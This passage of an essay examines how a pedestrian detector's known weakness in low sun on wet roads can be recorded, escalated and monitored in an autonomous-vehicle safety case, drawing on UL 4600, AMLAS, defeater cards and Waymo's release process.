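Whether that figure is acceptable depends on what the team compares it with. A common rule is that an automated car should cause fewer injuries and deaths than a good human driver, and a company can apply that rule to all its driving combined. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard UL 4600 assesses a product's overall risk instead of each individual risk, and leaves the definition of "safe" to the writer of the safety case. The company could therefore accept the weakness because its cars do so well on dry days. If the risk team had the record, it would at least know that it was making this trade.

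### A decision for every finding

The company could address findings that developers never pass on by keeping each ticket open until someone records the ODD attributes involved and the decision made about them. The ticket headed "Low recall in slice 14" would then have to include sun elevation and road surface, and a safety engineer searching for either would find it.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves a release. Staff investigate the cause of each bug reported from road driving or simulation, rate it by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and decide what to do about it. The work is complete only when every bug in scope has a decision. If a risk remains above "very low" after they try to reduce it, they declare it an "Escalated Issue", which has a deadline and needs its own review and approval.

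A developer could still record "deferred to next retraining" as its decision. Deferral is reasonable if the fault does no harm in the meantime, so the rule should require the developer to state what protects people until the retraining.

One objection is that reviewers will have too many minor findings to read. A detector with 400 misses in testing might produce dozens of clusters, and a risk team that has to read them all will soon start skimming. Waymo uses its "very low" cutoff to escalate only the larger risks. But the finding about low sun and wet roads was lost in this kind of sorting, when developers ranked it by its frequency in the test images.

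The sorting would work better if developers used the highest frequency in any city on the expansion list and the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. From the test images alone, developers would estimate that misses in low sun on a wet road affect 0.4% of pedestrians (0.29 × 1.5%). The cautious calculation for the northern city gives 4.1% (0.34 × 12%). With a cutoff of 1%, the finding would reach the risk team only under the cautious calculation. The team could also receive a list with one line for each finding below the cutoff, and read a few of those tickets to check the sorting.

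### The wording, the average and the raw failures

Findings also reach the approval document in a vaguer form. For example, a technical writer turned the 71% into "performance may be reduced in poor visibility". The tester who found the problem would have spotted the mistake quickly, so the company could require whoever found a problem to confirm the wording before the risk team sees it.

Waymo does something close to this. According to Favarò and colleagues, each test method has an owner, who writes a report on the release and presents it to senior leaders. Safety experts who did not develop or run the methods write the safety case. The owners then check that the safety case describes each method, its coverage and its limitations correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. A method's owner may not know about one cluster of misses, so the check would be stronger if it included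 the person who found them. Favarò and colleagues do not report how often the process catches an error.

Simple arithmetic is good evidence that reporting results by condition also prevents dilution. A separate row for low sun on a wet road shows the 71% that is lost in the average. Waymo sets minimum passing scores for separate groups of scenarios in its collision-avoidance tests. But it grades each group as a whole, so good results in other scenarios can mask a failure, just as they can across an ODD. If the cars beat the benchmark by 5 points in nine scenarios and fall 30 points short in the tenth, the group still averages 1.5 points above the benchmark.

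An independent reviewer could avoid both problems by looking at the failures themselves. In half an hour, this could reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in the full test log. Of the detector's 400 misses, 87 happened in low sun on a wet road. A reviewer who looked at 30 randomly chosen missed pedestrians should expect to see six or seven in those conditions, and would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least three. Among 30 random test images, the same reviewer would probably see none.

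Independent review is much less useful without this access. JPMorgan's model reviewers were independent and found a weakness in a model, but they approved it without checking that anyone had fixed the problem. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely used method for building safety cases for learned components, requires evidence that the people who verified a model worked independently of those who developed it. The verifiers could meet that requirement and still report only an average.

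### Doubts that stay in the safety case

AMLAS does more to carry the finding through to the approval, through its "erroneous behaviour log". Engineers use the results of internal testing and verification to predict the model's errors, and record these predictions in the log. The safety case must then show that the rest of the system can detect each dangerous error and respond acceptably. If the 71% is in the log, the engineers can't finish the safety case until they have dealt with it.

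A team that knows about glare from low sun on a wet road could still deal with it badly. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If a detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. But glare lasts for many frames, so the errors would not be independent and the vote would help little. In another example, a car hands control back to the driver when the light level drops too far. That check would not react to glare, because the scene is very bright.

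In a safety case, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. For the claim "the camera and radar rarely miss the same person", a defeater would be "unless water on the road affects both". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording such doubts. They turned the criteria into a one-page card that covers where the doubt came from, what triggers it, which claim it affects, what the team has done about it, what risk remains and where reviewers disagree.

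The main example involves glare. A drone combines radar, a camera and position signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. When the sun is near the horizon or cloud partly covers the view, the sensors can disagree, and the drone switches between "avoid" and "ignore". The card reports this in 15 of 100 test missions. The engineers had assumed that several sensors would make up for one another's errors, but combining poorly calibrated sensors made shared errors worse. The proposed fix is to stop the camera from pointing close to the sun. According to the card, this is not possible on every aircraft, and some risk of missing another aircraft remains.

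An analyst who had to fill in the card's entry for underlying assumptions might have questioned the calculation for the pedestrian detector, which multiplied two average miss rates as if they were independent on every street. The example also has small errors of the kind that make a claim hard to trace. The card and the accompanying text give the affected claim different numbers. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit without explaining how the two figures relate, so a reviewer would have to ask.

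In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from papers published between 2004 and 2024. Several were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The researchers also often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters at all. Their sources were mostly academic publications, and companies may record more doubts internally. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so outsiders can examine at least one such argument.

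Readers may mistake a long list of doubts for a complete one, and a company might exploit this. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its safety case with harmless doubts and leaves out serious ones. A list based on human descriptions of the road will also omit failures that nobody would think to describe, which is why Ryan and McDermid distrust detailed domain descriptions.

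The company can reduce the false assurance by listing what it tested beside what it found, including the number of pedestrians in each combination of conditions. It can also report how often testers find new failures. Waymo uses how often it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury as one sign of how many remain unknown. Nobody should treat a list of 30 failure conditions as finished if testers found four new ones last month. A month with no new failures could mean that the list is nearly complete or that testers were looking in the same places.

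It is still unclear whether any of this makes products safer. Gohar and colleagues tried their card on two case studies and left user studies to future work. The first version of AMLAS also left its validation on case studies for later. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the evidence that safety cases in general are beneficial as inconclusive. Engineers mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are few events to count, and the way they write them varies widely between industries.

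### Confidence that changes with the weather

A safety case usually makes one claim for the whole ODD, even though the detector is far more reliable at noon than in low sun on a wet road. In their 2025 work on a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried to link the safety case to current conditions.

The researchers begin with what the car has to do, such as detect an obstacle, and list the surroundings that each ability depends on. For each hazard they draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The conditions at the ends of the branches become ODD attributes with measurable limits. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. Experts fill in the tables at first, and simulation results can refine them.

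The network also includes evidence about the model itself: how well the data represent the relevant scenarios, how well the model did in testing, and the model's uncertainty. The researchers measure this uncertainty by running the model several times with some of its internal connections randomly switched off and seeing how much the answers vary.

While the car is driving, the network combines all this with sensor readings to produce a confidence score. Suppose the sun is low and the car estimates a 60% chance that the road is wet. With detection rates of 71% on wet roads and 98.4% on dry ones, the chance of detecting a pedestrian is

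$$0.6 \times 0.71 + 0.4 \times 0.984 \approx 0.82$$

The car could slow down whenever this number fell below, say, 0.95. It could do so without confirming that the road was wet, which is useful when no sensor measures water directly. The running system would also include the 71% as an entry in a table.

Somebody still has to put it there, and the published analysis might not prompt them to. Its table of conditions lists sun angle under object detection but wet road surfaces only under braking. Most people would think of a wet road that way, but it would leave reflected glare out of the part of the network that deals with detection. The measure of data coverage also has a weakness, because it divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the dataset, so 150 images out of 10,000 score the same as 15,000 out of a million.

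Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a working tool and ran it in CARLA, a driving simulator, while a script changed the weather. The network used the weather, road type and speed to produce confidence scores as the car drove, which shows the parts can work together. The researchers report no test of whether a score of 0.8 means the detector is right 80% of the time, no collision figures and no comparison with a simpler monitor. The method is a promising way to connect a finding to a runtime check, but there is no evidence yet that the check would prevent an accident.

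### Testing assumptions on the road

Some of what the risk team approves is a prediction, such as the 4% frequency in the target city. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about surroundings that developers don't control, and suggests monitoring in operation as one way to manage it.

UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators, each defined as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody must respond. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists possible responses, from driving more slowly to closing an area or taking the whole fleet off the road.

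The company could attach three indicators to its record:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The condition makes up at most 5% of encounters in this city | Share of pedestrians met in low sun after recent rain | 5% |
| The cars do not drive in the excluded condition | Driverless trips in low sun after recent rain | 0 |
| Camera and radar rarely miss the same person | Pedestrians in the condition whom only one sensor detects | Set from test results |

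The count of trips shows when a company has approved a restriction but released the product without it. If the engineers postponed the switch-off, the count would rise above zero on the first wet evening. JPMorgan's reviewers had no such signal when the bank failed to automate its spreadsheets.

Comparing the sensors provides a leading indicator, which gives a warning before anybody is hurt. Collision counts are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. In every 100 encounters in low sun on a wet road, the radar should detect about 28 people whom the camera misses, while both sensors should miss one or two. Disagreements between the sensors therefore reveal the camera's weakness much sooner than accidents would.

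Indicators can also reveal conditions that nobody knew about at approval, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests. If the detector starts to miss people on a street where every listed condition is favourable, the list is incomplete.

But Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. If the company launches its service in June, the share of encounters in low sun on a wet road could stay under 5% until November and then pass it within a few weeks. The warning may also come too late for anyone to respond. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by flagging any accident that happened without an earlier warning. Their work is early, and they note that researchers have not studied the limits of these indicators well.

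### When an approval runs out

The record is valid only for the current model version because the next version may have a different weakness. AMLAS has developers repeat its deployment stage for every update, and UL 4600 has them consider whether the indicators need to change too.

Each Waymo approval applies to one configuration in specified places. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes readiness as "not a one-time event", and the company reassesses it for new software, new vehicles and wider ODDs. The Safety Board can also limit how many miles the fleet drives in each city. Favarò and colleagues give rain as a reason, because rainfall in two cities can be within the permitted range even when one is much wetter. For the pedestrian detector, the board could approve the target city and withhold approval for the northern one.

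Waymo's recalls show the limits of such a process. The company described its criteria in May 2025, and the software version that could drive around stopped school buses went into service that August. Reviewing each release did not prevent that fault, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many other faults the reviews have caught. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that companies in the industry do not agree on how to show that a car is ready.

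Reapproval takes time, and a company that retrains every few months can't repeat every test. It could at least rerun the tests that led to each open record and collect new images of the conditions tested, since developers may have trained the new version on the old images.

### When the tester disagrees

All these practices depend on people reporting problems even when a release date is close. At the company, the tester might think "deferred to next retraining" is the wrong decision but have nobody to tell except the manager who made it. A protected channel would let the tester send the record directly to the risk team, which would have to answer in writing. The manager could not block the message or punish the tester for sending it.

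Waymo's senior leaders can question technical experts directly during a review, according to Favarò and colleagues. This is useful, but it depends on the leaders knowing what to ask. Gohar and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep rejected objections and the replies to them, because these can be as informative as the arguments that were accepted. Their cards list contributors' expertise instead of their names, which protects them a little, though in a team of four everyone will know who wrote what.

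Neither source measures whether people speak up more as a result. A company could test a channel by planting a known fault in a trial release and checking whether the testers' warning reaches the risk team.

Lawyers may object that such a record would be evidence against the company after a crash, and managers who fear this may decide not to test for low sun on wet roads at all. This objection is serious because a failure is more dangerous if nobody has measured it, even if measuring it leads to argument.

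However, the company's test log already contains the 87 misses, and the closed ticket alone would suggest that the company knew about them and did nothing. A record with a restriction, an owner and a working runtime check would show that it responded. Such a record is weakest as a defence when the company accepts the risk without reducing it, which is also when the risk team should be most reluctant to sign.
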